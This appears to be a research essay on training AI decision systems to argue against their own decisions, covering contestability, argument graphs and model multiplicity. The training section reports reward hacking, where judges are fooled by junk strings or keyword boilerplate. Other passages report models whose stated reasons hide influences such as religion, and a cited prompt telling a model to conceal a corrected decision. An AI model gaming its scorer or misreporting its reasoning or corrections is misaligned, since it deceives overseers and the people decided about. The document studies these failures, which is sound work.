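# Training AI systems to produce the strongest case against their own decisions

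## What it means for a system to argue against its own decision

Lenders, employers and public agencies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about individual people, such as whether to grant a loan, invite an applicant to interview or pay a benefit. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) says that US federal agencies alone have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of them designated high-impact. A person who is refused usually receives a short statement of the reasons, and sometimes advice on how to do better next time. A more demanding rule would also require the system to produce the strongest case against its own decision, and would give that case to the person affected.

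From here on, an "opposing case" means everything a system produces against its own decision. It has three parts. Counterarguments are reasons to think the decision is wrong. Missing evidence consists of facts that the system lacked or had wrong, and that could change the decision. Reversal criteria are findings that would require the decision to change, stated before anyone reviews the case. The decision subject is the person the system decides about, and the reviewer is the person or model that rules on whether a challenged decision stands.

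### A refused loan

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and the bank approves anyone whose estimate is above 0.70. One applicant gets 0.62, so the bank refuses her. Her file contains a default (an unpaid debt) that belongs to someone with the same name. She has also paid her rent on time for five years, but the model had no record of those payments.

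*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers a formal description that fits this case. Let x̃ be the facts on file, p̂ the bank's model and τ the threshold. The bank approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, and here it declines because p̂(x̃) is 0.62 and τ is 0.70. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically correct if it is the one the bank would reach if it had the applicant's true facts x and knew the true probability p(x) that someone with those facts repays. A decision is normatively correct if it matches what the bank cares about, which is whether this applicant would repay.

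The namesake's default is an error in x̃. The applicant can object to it on the bank's own terms, because the bank never meant to score her on someone else's debts. The model does not consider rent at all, so correcting every entry in the file would still leave out her rent payments. Those payments bear directly on whether she would repay, and Freiesleben and colleagues class such evidence as the strongest ground for reversal when it is weighty enough to overrule the prediction. Neither fact guarantees her the loan, and the bank would have to run the model again without the default to find out whether the estimate clears 0.70.

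An ordinary letter of explanation might read:

> We have refused your application because your credit history includes a default, which brings your estimated chance of repayment below the level we require. Making all payments on time and reducing what you owe would improve your chances next time.

An opposing case might read:

> Your estimate was 0.62 and we require 0.70, so a fairly small error could have caused the refusal. One recorded default counted against you, and you may want to check that it is yours. We had no information about your rent, and proof that you pay it regularly could support your application. We must approve the loan if the default belongs to someone else and a new estimate without it is above 0.70.

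An alert applicant could spot the false default from the first letter if the letter names it, but nothing in the letter would prompt her to mention her rent. She knows the truth about both facts but not which ones matter to the bank, while the bank's system can identify which facts matter but not whether they are true. Much of the value of an opposing case would come from combining the two kinds of knowledge. The rent payments also expose a difficulty with reversal criteria. The model has no input for them, so a new estimate cannot show how much they should count, and a reviewer has to judge.

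The first letter is close to what developers now build. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) studies a loan model. When an applicant is refused, the prompt asks the model for the main reasons in plain language and some "specific, doable steps" for next time, but not for grounds on which to dispute the refusal. The prompt also tells the model to redo an evaluation it got wrong and to write to the applicant without any sign that an earlier decision was corrected.

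### Contesting, and what it is not

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and should be reversed. European data protection law gives people a right to do this for some automated decisions, but there is less agreement on what they need to use that right. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) treats a decision as contestable when the person affected receives information that gives them grounds to demand its withdrawal, and it distinguishes contestability from justification and from recourse.

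Justification concerns the model as a whole. The bank has to show that its model is reliable and fair across all applicants, and experts supply the proof by testing and auditing it. If they find that the model is right 95% of the time, that may justify using it, but a refused applicant still can't tell whether her refusal is among the 5% of decisions that are wrong.

Recourse is advice on what to change to get a different decision next time. It assumes that the applicant accepts the refusal as sound and that the bank tells her how to qualify. Telling our applicant to make her payments on time is recourse, but it doesn't help her because she already does. Contesting a decision means challenging the one already made, on the suspicion that it was a mistake, so different facts are useful. For example, a job applicant can't act on being told that she would have got an interview if she were three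 years younger, but this may be excellent evidence of discrimination.

Huang and Grote also stress that contesting a decision is adversarial. An institution that helps people find its errors may lose trust or face liability, so it has some reason to choose explanations that suit itself, a practice known as explanation hacking. The same worry applies to an opposing case, because it comes from the party whose decision it challenges.

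An explanation tells someone why the system decided as it did. That can help them contest the decision, but often only by luck. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly. She can see the mistake if the explanation mentions the ratio, but not if it mentions only some other factor that would also have changed the outcome. Showing her the record and asking whether it is right would be more reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar view of the standard technical methods for explaining models. Even combined with sensible intuitions about lending, these methods show at most that the model errs somewhere among cases like the applicant's, which is a weak reason to overturn the decision about her.

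True explanations can fail even at the easier job of recourse, which is showing people how to get a different decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) scored 141,750 explanations that 20 language models wrote for requests denied under fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. The model's explanation was accurate but cited only the assets, so a family that acted on it would have been refused again. In six of the seven rule systems, when two or more separate reasons applied, citing a single correct one almost never gave the person a workable way to get approved. The strongest models did much better, giving workable explanations in 92% to 99% of denials that had several reasons. Still, checking whether an explanation was correct was close to useless for telling whether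 it would help. The same problem is likely when evaluating opposing cases, since a counterargument can be true and make no difference to the outcome.

Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision, and they adopt the lower standard. An opposing case would address both standards, because its counterarguments and the missing evidence it identifies give a reason to review the decision, and its reversal criteria specify in advance what would overturn it in that particular case.

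Other writers use "contestability" more broadly. Huang and Grote contrast their account with Alfrink and colleagues' framework for contestable AI, which aims to protect people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by ensuring that humans can intervene. The framework treats this intervention as part of a continuing relationship between decision subjects and those who control the system. On that view, many questions about whether to deploy a model at all fall under contestability. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, also include influence over a system's future decision-making, and they use "recourse" for disputing an outcome, which is nearly the reverse of Huang and Grote's usage. Huang and Grote's narrower sense of contestability suits the opposing case better, because an opposing case concerns one decision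 about one person. But they assume that the machine decides alone, which leaves out cases where an official makes the final decision on a model's recommendation. In those cases, the model can argue against its recommendation but cannot account for what the official did with it.

### Who would read it

The first reader is the decision subject. According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), this person needs information to understand the decision, to decide whether to contest it, and to use as grounds if they do. Our applicant needs plain language and a short list of things to check or send in. She probably does not need to know how the model weighs credit history.

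The reviewer may need that. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for guaranteed access to whatever a meaningful review requires, including material about the model when the reasoning in a case depends on it. For the loan, that would mean access to the source of the default record, the means to rerun the estimate, and the reversal criteria as they stood before the applicant replied.

An auditor examines many decisions at once to judge whether the opposing cases are generally good, since one weak case proves little. If a thousand refusals carry the same two stock objections, or if the cases consistently omit a type of error that appeals keep uncovering, something is wrong with how the system writes them. Auditors therefore need the cases in a consistent form, along with the results of any review. The same records can reveal faults in the deciding system, and Moreira and colleagues count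 finding such blind spots among the main purposes of contestability.

### Training by reward

Developers could simply ask a language model for an opposing case, but they would probably have to train it to write good ones reliably. The usual training method has a serious weakness for this task.

A language model begins as a program that continues text. Developers then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the loop. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts and each response receives a score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This repeats over a great many batches. In symbols, the adjustment to the weights θ is proportional to

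Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

where πθ(a | s) is the probability that the model produces response a to prompt s. The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more likely, and Ψ measures how good the response was, often relative to other responses to the same prompt. If Ψ is negative, the response becomes less likely. Truth and usefulness enter only through the score.

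The score can come from people's stated preferences, from an automatic check against a known answer, or from a rubric, a list of criteria applied by a second language model called a model judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes all three and notes that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the scorer. Few real decisions come with a complete list of their flaws, so training on opposing cases would depend heavily on model judges. The rubric's criteria might include whether the case names a verifiable fact or states a finding that would reverse the decision.

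Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies a crude form of it on mathematics problems. Some model judges mark an answer as correct when it consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". One judge accepted these on 63% and 61% of problems, respectively. If the model in training happens to produce such a string and the judge rewards it, training makes the string more common, and the model may eventually stop solving problems.

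Lyu and colleagues could predict which trick would take hold first by multiplying how often the model already produced each trick by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. This product predicted the correct trick in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone did so in only six. The experimenters had planted the tricks in an earlier stage of training, since a small model rarely produces them unaided, and exploitation appeared only on hard problems. But the same reasoning applies to a system arguing against its own decisions. A model can easily produce the objection "This decision may rest on incomplete information", and a careless judge might well reward it, even though it fits every refused applicant equally.

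*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a closer parallel, in which an automatic optimizer rewrote a prompt to raise the marks that a model judge gave to written rationales. The judge put heavy weight on certain keywords, so the optimizer began every rationale with boilerplate full of them. This raised the marks without improving the content. Lambert considers some over-optimization of this kind unavoidable whenever the reward comes from a learned model, although developers can limit it, for example by penalising the model being trained for drifting too far from its starting point.

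### What already exists

Several parts of the proposal exist as working systems. Algocate, a 2021 tool by Henin and Le Métayer, generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that it is hard to use in practice because someone must first write out all the norms behind the decision in formal logic and rank the strength of every type of argument. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), avoids some of this work by starting from ordinary policy documents. It builds a general network of arguments for each possible decision, which people can then contest.

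One reason for ArgEval is that a model's account of its own reasoning can be inaccurate. This is also a problem for opposing cases, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. A counterargument about what weighed most in the decision is worth little if the model has misdescribed its reasoning, but a suggestion that the applicant check whether the default is really theirs can still be useful, because they can test it against the facts.

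Two position papers propose related systems. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, argue for systems that present competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, want systems that can assess the grounds of a challenge and revise how they decide. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models wrote the most convincing case for either side of a legal dispute, but the decision they argued against was not their own. Researchers have also trained models to criticise their own answers, to argue opposite sides before a judge (debate), and to report their own shortcomings in a second output scored only for honesty (a confession). Those experiments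 mostly concern answers to questions rather than decisions that affect someone, such as a refused applicant.

Caputo's legal proposals come closest to the full proposal. He suggests that agencies use AI to write individual denial notices. For a disability claim, for example, the notice would identify what the medical evidence failed to establish and what the claimant would have to show on appeal. He adds that such notices need safeguards against justifications "designed to discourage appeals". For proposed regulations, he would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them. Together, these come fairly close to an opposing case. However, the denial notice still treats the decision as correct on the evidence submitted, and it doesn't commit the agency to anything if the claimant supplies what was missing. Caputo thinks current models could write the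 notices, but he has not built a system that does. Nobody appears to have trained a deciding system to produce all three parts of an opposing case against its own decisions and tested the result on reviewers or on people who want to appeal.

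## Producing counterarguments and weighing them

A bank that wants counterarguments to its own refusals can get them in two ways. It can let its system decide as usual and then ask a language model to write objections. This works with any system the bank already has, but the objections may have little to do with what caused the refusal. Alternatively, the bank can have the system compute the decision from arguments for and against, so that defeating an argument also shifts the result. The weakness of this method is that the model usually sets the strength of each argument.

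### Objections written after the decision

Language models easily write plausible reasons for a decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that such text shows only that a model can produce a rationale, not that it has identified the source of the decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models for influences on their decisions that their stated reasons left out. The models decided on loan, hiring and university admissions applications, each in two versions that differed in one attribute. An attribute counted as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one loan application, adding a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but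 the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions.

These effects are small, and about a third of those detected have confidence intervals that include zero. Still, they show how an opposing case could fail to challenge the actual basis for a decision. An applicant given a careful rebuttal of the debt-to-income argument would be disputing a reason that the model can evidently use to support either decision.

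There is also evidence that a model's explanations carry real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had a second model predict how the first would decide a slightly different case, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

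Across 18 models, this ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Models therefore seem to have some self-knowledge. This counts against *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which argues that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about that process. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men, citing a principle of not intervening, then intervened when the researchers swapped the genders.

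Better prompting does not necessarily help. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt made their edits smaller and closer to what people would pick out, but less likely to change the decision. A developer who polished opposing cases until they looked right to human readers could likewise make them less likely to change the model's decision.

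These experiments all concern a model's reasons for its decision, and none required the model to argue against it. A case against a decision still has to start from some account of what supported it.

### Computing the decision from arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues took the second route in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025). Their system judges whether a claim is true or false in four steps.

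1. A language model writes one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. This is a graph of depth one. At depth two, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those arguments, which makes six arguments below the claim.
2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which expresses how strong the argument is before anyone has answered it. The claim gets a base score too, either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
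3. A fixed formula combines the scores, starting with the outermost arguments and working inwards.
4. The system calls the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

The formula is known as DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first merges all the attackers of an argument into one number and all its supporters into another. For strengths s₁ to sₙ, the merged value is

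1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

or 0 if there are none. Two attackers of strength 0.5 therefore merge into 0.75. Call the merged attack A and the merged support S. An argument with base score v then ends up with strength

- v − v(A − S) if attack outweighs support
- v + (1 − v)(S − A) if support outweighs attack
- v if the two are equal.

The multipliers v and 1 − v represent the room left to fall or rise, so the result always stays between 0 and 1.

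Everything after step 2 is arithmetic that anyone can repeat. Freedman and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful because the final step uses exactly the arguments and scores shown. The system also produces counterarguments as a by-product, since it has to write the losing side's arguments before it can decide.

### The refused loan as an argument graph

Suppose the bank in the earlier example decides this way. The claim is "refuse this applicant", with a neutral base score of 0.5. The recorded default supports refusal and has a base score of 0.7. There are no attacking arguments yet, so the strength of the refusal is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the bank refuses.

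The applicant now objects that the default belongs to someone else. This objection has a score of 0.8 and attacks only the argument about the default, whose score falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14. She also sends her rent record, which attacks the refusal directly with a score of 0.6. Attack now exceeds support by 0.6 − 0.14 = 0.46, so the refusal's score drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.27, and the bank should approve the loan.

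| Arguments in the graph | Strength of "refuse" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 0.85 | Refuse |
| Default, answered by "wrong person" | 0.57 | Refuse |
| Default and rent record | 0.55 | Refuse |
| Default, "wrong person" and rent record | 0.27 | Approve |

With these scores, neither objection is enough alone. This would be very useful for the applicant to know, but she could not learn it from a letter that listed both objections in ordinary prose. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check with a system that removes one argument at a time from a graph, recomputes the outcome, and reports which arguments the decision depended on.

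The example also assumes that the lender bases its decision on the argument graph, which most lenders do not. The bank described earlier uses a statistical estimate of repayment. If it kept that model and drew a graph afterwards to explain the result, defeating an argument in the graph would not change the decision. To get the benefit, the bank would have to use the graph to make the decision.

### What a challenge can change

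Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument against a claim, or adding a new one, can never make the claim stronger. Likewise, raising the score of an argument for the claim, or adding a new one, can never make it weaker. In their example, the system wrongly labels a claim false because of an opposing argument scored at 0.9. A user who spots the fallacy in that argument and lowers its score to 0.5 gets the correct label.

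This guarantee covers only the direction of any change. A valid objection may leave the result on the same side of the threshold, as each of the applicant's two did on its own, or may not move it at all. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, adding others leaves the merged attack at 1. Freedman and colleagues note that a different formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies stricter versions of both properties.

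Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, start from a desired result and ask what would have to change to produce it. In their graphs, each link between two arguments has a weight from 0 to 1 that expresses how much one argument matters to the other. They prove that a claim can reach every strength between a minimum and a maximum that are easy to compute. In the loan example, changing only the weights and keeping the base scores fixed could give the refusal any strength from 0.20 to 0.85. Their algorithm measures how sensitive the result is to each weight and adjusts the weights step by step until the claim reaches the target. It succeeded on every recommender-style graph they tested, but those graphs were randomly generated, not drawn from real disputes. The method also doesn't determine which target is right, so a bank could use it to find weights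 that uphold a refusal as easily as an applicant could use it to find weights that overturn one.

According to Leofante and colleagues, a contestable system needs more than a graph. It has to explain its decisions and be able to redress a fault that someone has successfully pointed out. The challenger needs grounds for the challenge, and the two sides need a way to interact. In their loan example, a rule denies credit to anyone without continuous employment and treats every career break as an interruption. An applicant could object that an employer encouraged the break for training. Redress would then mean rewriting the rule to allow exceptions for training or parental leave.

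In this scheme, the challenger must find the grounds for a challenge. If the system under challenge had to produce the opposing case, it would do much of that work itself. It knows its own rules but has less reason to search hard. The paper also acknowledges that combining these pieces into a complete working system will take considerable engineering, so it provides more support for the design than for any claim about results.

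### Accuracy

Freedman and colleagues compared their system with three simpler approaches: asking the model directly whether a claim was true, asking it for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and counting anything above 50 as "true", and asking it to reason step by step first. They used claims adapted from three sets of questions: one about common misconceptions, one that requires several steps of reasoning, and one from medical examinations. The table gives the share of correct answers for two OpenAI models, with argument graphs of depth one.

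| Claims and model | Asked directly | Confidence score | Step-by-step reasoning | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| Several steps, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 74% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 71% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

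The paper concludes that performance is comparable, which is fair for the last column of the results table. The column before it matters more for contesting decisions, because that version starts neutral and the arguments alone determine its answer. It did worse than asking the model directly in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset tested. The more accurate version, in the last column, gets much of its accuracy from the model's initial judgment of the claim, before any arguments, and the graph contains no reasons for that judgment.

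These are old models, but a test from November 2026 had a similar result with a newer one. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 questions about real disputes, such as which side won a debate or whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case. The model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly. With the method of Freedman and colleagues and a neutral start, it was right 65.7% of the time at depth one and 64.6% at depth two.

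Han and colleagues then built a better version. It writes arguments from the standpoint of each speaker in the dispute, scores each argument's validity and relevance separately, and takes its starting score from a second model specialised for choosing between fixed options. This version reached 78.4%, against 77.0% for the second model alone. With a neutral starting score, it fell to 74.8%, about the same as asking DeepSeek directly.

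A language model asked to judge from the same arguments, links and scores reached only 75.1%, so the formula added something that reading the arguments did not. The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When its confidence was 80% or more, they corrected 25 errors but introduced 33. If that pattern carries over to lending, weighing arguments would be most useful for applicants near the threshold and might do slight harm elsewhere. But predicting who won a debate is very different from judging whether a refusal was correct, and nobody in these experiments was challenging a decision about themselves.

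### Challenges that change later decisions

In the systems described so far, a successful challenge corrects only one case. If the bank's system treats a namesake's default as the applicant's own, it will make the same mistake with the next person. ArgEval, the system that starts from policy documents, addresses this by reusing its general graphs across cases. Each argument has a condition attached, such as an age range. For a new case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, the system drops the arguments whose conditions are not met, and DF-QuAD computes the strength of those that remain. Editing an argument in the general graph therefore affects every later case to which it applies.

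Its developers tested this on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. They wrote 360 patient descriptions and scored nine treatments for each. In one case the system wrongly ranked both surgery and high-dose radiotherapy above a suitable drug. The graph for high-dose radiotherapy contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better on a lower dose, but four supporting arguments outweighed the two attacking ones, so the developers slightly adjusted the arguments' scores. For surgery, the system already contained the grounds against operating but did not detect that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so the developers clarified two descriptions that guide how it extracts facts. These repairs, prompted by a single patient, raised the share of scores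 that matched the correct recommendations from 80.1% to 87.8% across the whole set.

The gain is real, but the test conditions favoured it. The developers deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with middling performance, and the same language model scored 87.8% when they asked it directly about each treatment. The patients also differed in only a few respects. A third of them had tumours in the thalamus, so clarifying one description could correct many answers. Applicants for loans or benefits vary much more, so a typical correction would probably affect fewer of them.

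When many decisions share a rule, changing it in response to one challenge also affects the others. A bank that accepted the applicant's objection could count a default only if a second identifier, such as a date of birth, matches, which would protect everyone with a common name. A mistaken or self-serving edit would affect just as many people, so an institution would need to test each change on past cases before adopting it.

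### The model scores its own arguments

The result of the loan calculation is only as reliable as the scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and in most of these systems the model that wrote the arguments also assigns the scores. If it had given the "wrong person" objection 0.5 instead of 0.8 and the rent record 0.3 instead of 0.6, which would not look absurd, the refusal would have ended at 0.525 and stood. Both objections would still be shown and would appear to have been taken into account. A high starting score has a similar effect. If the model had started with 0.95 for "refuse", the two objections with their original scores would have lowered it only to 0.51.

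Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, tested four ways of obtaining the scores. One was to ask the model for a number, and the other three were to have it write several versions of an argument and measure how far they agreed. Asking directly gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 of 36 set-ups and was never significantly worse than the best method. However, the models were small, the researchers ran each experiment once, and they judged the scores only by whether the final verdict was right. Scores can lead to mostly correct verdicts and still consistently undervalue a particular kind of objection.

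Hidden influences could also return through the scores. A model that judges the same debt-to-income ratio differently depending on the applicant's religion could score the same argument at 0.8 for one person and 0.5 for another. The calculation would use those scores correctly, but the graph would not show that religion caused the difference. An auditor could look for this by changing one attribute at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and comparing the scores as well as the decisions.

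Repeating an argument can also tilt the result. Jin and colleagues warn that near-duplicate arguments push strengths towards their limits. If the bank's system listed the default three times in different words, each at 0.7, and the applicant's objection answered only one, the refusal's strength would be 0.66 even with the rent record included. ARGORA compares the wording of each new argument with those already in the graph and discards any that are too similar. This removes paraphrases, but two differently worded arguments can still rest on the same false record.

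Splitting the work between models may help. When Han and colleagues took the starting score from the second model instead of the one that wrote the arguments, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 78.4%, though they chose that model for its skill at such judgements, not for its independence. A bank could also let the reviewer set the scores, so that someone accountable for the decisive judgement makes it. Freedman and colleagues expect that people would differ widely in how strong they consider the same argument. Two reviewers could then reach opposite results from the same graph, but they could see which score they disagreed about.

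## Missing evidence and the conditions for reversal

Two reviewers who weigh the same objections differently will keep reaching different results unless someone decides beforehand which findings reverse a refusal. To write such conditions, a bank has to decide what evidence should count, and Freiesleben and colleagues derive the answer from the bank's own commitments. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and by setting a threshold of 0.70 it has chosen how much risk to accept. An applicant who shows that a refusal breaks one of these commitments doesn't have to persuade the bank to change its values. This is useful because most such disputes are negotiated out of court.

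### Three kinds of evidence

A refusal can be wrong about the person (normatively incorrect) or wrong given the data about her (epistemically incorrect). Someone whose data justify an estimate of 0.60 may still repay in full, in which case refusing her was normatively incorrect but epistemically correct. Nobody can observe at the time of the decision whether she would repay, so a challenge has to rely on other evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds: errors in the recorded facts, facts the model never considered, and disagreement among equally good models.

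Recorded facts can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as when an applicant changes jobs, a credit history lists the same debt twice, or a court record belongs to someone with the same name. Suppose the applicant proves the true value, and the model approves her once the bank enters it. If the model is right, the refusal was wrong given the corrected data. The bank can hardly dispute that the model is right, because it relies on it.

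Facts the model didn't use can justify reversing a decision even when every entry on file is correct. A student accused of cheating can produce dated drafts and a version history, and a professor would take them into account. In the loan example, the rent payments are such facts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all available evidence. They prove that if predictions are as good as the data allow, adding facts never raises the expected number of decisions that are wrong about the person. But the proof averages over everyone and assumes that the bank sees the extra facts whether they help or hurt, while real applicants will send in only what helps them. The model also can't use the applicant's rent payments, so she has to explain why they should change the result.

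### What standard explanations can show

Three common techniques test a model by changing its inputs. A counterfactual explanation finds a similar case that gets a different decision. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, to show whether each fact raises or lowers the estimate. Anchors finds a set of facts that almost always produces the same decision in nearby cases. People can compare the results with their own sense that similar loan applicants deserve the same answer, that a higher income shouldn't hurt an application, and that certain facts should be enough to decide it.

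Freiesleben and colleagues use a toy example to show why a correct intuition is not enough. Each applicant has a single feature x, between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repayment. The approval threshold is 0.5, so the bank should approve everyone with x of 0.5 or more. Its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so the bank approves only applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

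| Technique | Applicant | What looks wrong | Where the model errs | Decision on this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | x = 0.20, refused | Someone at 0.26 gets approval | The approval at 0.26 | Correct |
| LIME | x = 0.60, approved | A higher x lowers the estimate | The estimate of 0.90 at 0.55 | Correct |
| Anchors | x = 0.55, approved | Any x between 0.25 and 0.75 secures approval | The approval at 0.49 | Correct |

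In each row the explanation exposes an error, but the error concerns someone else. This can also happen with real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and found a refused applicant who would have been approved for asking to borrow 38 more, 1,382 instead of 1,344. The tree plainly has a fault, but the fault may be that it approves the larger loan. The tree classified 68% of test cases correctly, and approving everyone would have been correct for 70%, so its accuracy already showed that it makes mistakes.

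Under the lower standard that Huang and Grote adopt, an oddity like this might still justify a review. But most models err somewhere, so that standard would also justify reviewing many sound decisions. Counterfactuals are much stronger evidence of discrimination. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The first change is smaller, but the second gives him grounds to complain about his own rejection, because the employer may not use race at all. Finding such a counterfactual can take many attempts, since a decision may change only when two attributes change together. With ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to try.

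### Disagreement among equally good models

Training a model involves choices with no single right answer, such as which random numbers to start from. Different choices produce models with nearly the same accuracy, called a Rashomon set after the film in which witnesses give credible but conflicting accounts of a crime. Predictive multiplicity occurs when these models produce different decisions about the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a loan applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

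Freiesleben and colleagues turn this disagreement into a lower bound on error. Take one applicant, and suppose the bank draws its model at random from all those that its procedure could have produced. Then

P(the model decides wrongly) ≥ min{P(the model approves), P(the model refuses)}

Here "wrongly" means wrongly given the applicant's facts. Whichever decision is correct, every model that makes the other one is wrong, so the share of wrong models is at least the smaller of the share that approves and the share that refuses. If the bank trains 100 equally good models and 40 would approve our applicant, the estimate is min{0.40, 0.60} = 0.40.

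The 0.40 is an error rate over the choice of model, not the probability that her refusal is wrong. If she should have been approved, the 60 models that refused her are wrong, including the bank's; if she should have been refused, the other 40 are wrong. The bound is 0.40 in both cases, so she can't use it to determine whether her refusal was correct. It would also be 0.40 if 60 models had approved her and 40 had refused, although she would then have a stronger complaint. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes multiplicity, which concerns whether a prediction could have been different, from correctness.

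The bound also assumes that the facts on file are true. If all 100 models count the namesake's default against the applicant, all 100 may refuse her, and the estimate will be zero even though the refusal rests on someone else's debt. Small samples lower the estimate too. With only two models and an even split among all possible ones, it averages 0.25 instead of 0.50, because the two agree half the time. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's details, so that a bank can't pick models that happen to agree with its decision.

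In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how common such disagreement is in one real setting. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built 78 similarly accurate alternatives from records of past releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, even though they weighted the facts very differently. Agreement could have been far lower, since by their formula 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time might agree on only 54% of cases. The disagreements clustered near the threshold, so this evidence would mostly help people with borderline scores. Other studies often find more disagreement, and Singh and Castillo suggest that the fairness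 and consistency requirements they placed on every model may have reduced it.

They propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal". Compared with their basic scoring model, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. They justify this trade-off by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A bank has no such duty, and under the equivalent rule it would have to lend to anyone whom at least one model approved.

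### Reversal criteria for the loan

Suppose the bank reruns its model on our applicant's file without the namesake's default, and the estimate rises from 0.62 to 0.74, above the threshold of 0.70. Under the opposing case sketched earlier, the bank would approve her if the default was not hers and a new estimate cleared the threshold. The bank can now drop the second condition, so the applicant knows before she collects any documents that proving the default is not hers will be enough.

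The three kinds of evidence support different commitments. A set of criteria for this refusal might look like this:

| Evidence | Finding | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recorded fact | The default belongs to someone else | Approve the loan, because the estimate without it is 0.74 |
| Disagreement among models | At least 30 of 100 randomly drawn models would approve her | Have a person review the refusal |
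| Fact never considered | Bank statements show five years of rent paid on time | Have a reviewer decide whether her chance of repayment is above 0.70, and explain the answer |

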